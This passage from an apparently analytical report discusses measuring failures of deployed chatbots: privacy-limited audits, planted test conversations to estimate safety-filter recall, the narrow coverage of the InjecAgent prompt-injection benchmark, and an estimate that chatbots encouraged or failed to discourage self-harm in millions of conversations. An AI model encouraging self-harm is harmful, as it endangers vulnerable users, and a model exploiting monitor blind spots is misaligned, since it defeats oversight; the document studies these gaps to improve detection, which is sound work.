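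Several measures would reduce this intrusion on privacy, though most make the audit less accurate. The company could remove names and places, but a reviewer may need the place to judge the danger. It could audit only people who agree, but those with something to hide would probably refuse. It could have a strong model read the sample and pass on only what looks serious, which protects privacy well but misses anything that both the model and the filter fail to recognize. A sensible compromise would be to have the model read most of the sample and people read a few hundred conversations per language in full, under strict rules on what they may record and whom they may tell.

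Matching two lists also intrudes on privacy, because someone has to work out whether two records concern the same person. Gjertsen and colleagues needed approval from data-protection, health, tax and research-ethics authorities. In the French study of homeless deaths, anonymity rules made the matching hard to check.

### Planted test cases

Testing with planted cases doesn't require reading users' conversations. Staff write harmful conversations, run them through the live product from test accounts, and count how many reach a reviewer and how long that takes. Doing this in each language and at different hours measures the model's recall and waiting time directly. If 60 of 100 planted Tamil conversations reach a reviewer, recall for conversations of that kind is probably between 50% and 70%. With 400 conversations and the same share reaching a reviewer, the range would narrow to about 55%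 to 65%.

The company can then correct its counts. If the filter found 60 confirmed failures in Tamil and its recall is 60%, the true number is about 100, or between 86 and 120 given the range for recall. *Nationally Consistent, Locally Incomplete* (2026) corrects official registers of rooftop solar panels in much the same way, using error rates from a checked sample and giving a range instead of a single figure.

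The correction is only as good as the planted cases, and people tend to write the failures they already have in mind. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed failures of AI agents, compared a set of 1,054 test cases called InjecAgent with the twelve kinds of setting in its own records. The test cases covered only three of these settings, and all were the same type of attack, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads. A monitor could therefore do very well on all 1,054 cases without being tested in most of the kinds of setting where agents have failed.

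Planted cases are also weak tests when they are plainly worded, since filters catch far less when a request is subtle. Good planted cases would start from real failures that the filter missed, and native speakers would rewrite them for their own language and region. Reviewers shouldn't know which cases are planted, or they may treat them differently. But someone else has to know, and be able to step in before a reviewer calls the police about a planted emergency.

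### What outsiders would need

Even one published percentage can help outsiders estimate harm. In October 2025, OpenAI said that around 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues combined this figure with user numbers and OpenAI's own test results to estimate that chatbots encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm or suicidal thoughts in about 4 million conversations with Americans in 2025, up from 2.4 million in 2024. Conversations on the subject roughly tripled in that time, so the chatbots seem to have become safer per conversation.

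The estimate of 4 million is probably too high because it applies failure rates from deliberately difficult test conversations to ordinary ones. It also assumes that other chatbots and their users resemble ChatGPT and its users. Still, studying the AI Incident Database's few matching entries, however thoroughly, would not have revealed the scale of the problem or the improvement.

To let outsiders run the whole model, a company would have to publish the following for each language, at least once a year:

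- the number of conversations, and a definition of a serious failure that stays the same from year to year
- the number of confirmed failures that monitors found, that users or outsiders found, and that both found independently
- the number of planted cases, how many the filter caught and how many reached a reviewer
- the number of unflagged conversations that reviewers audited, how they chose them and how many failures they found
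- typical and longest times to detection and response, for staffed hours, nights and weekends

The definition should specify what counts as one failure. *The Agent Incident Registry* records a coordinated attack once, however many victims it has. That is reasonable for a catalogue, but in an estimate, a fault that harmed 10,000 people would count the same as one that harmed a single user.

Companies already publish some of these figures in the EU and could produce others with little extra work. The number of incidents found by both monitors and outsiders seems to be the main unpublished figure, although recording it would take only one extra field in a company's incident log. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) argues that the most direct way to get the missing denominators is to work with the organisations that run AI systems and use their audit data.

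A regulator could require companies to report how many conversations they audited and how many test cases they planted, alongside the failures they found. Readers could then see how thoroughly each company searched, so careful companies wouldn't look worse than careless ones for finding more failures. For small languages, where a count of two or three might identify someone, the company could give the exact figures to an independent auditor and publish only a range.
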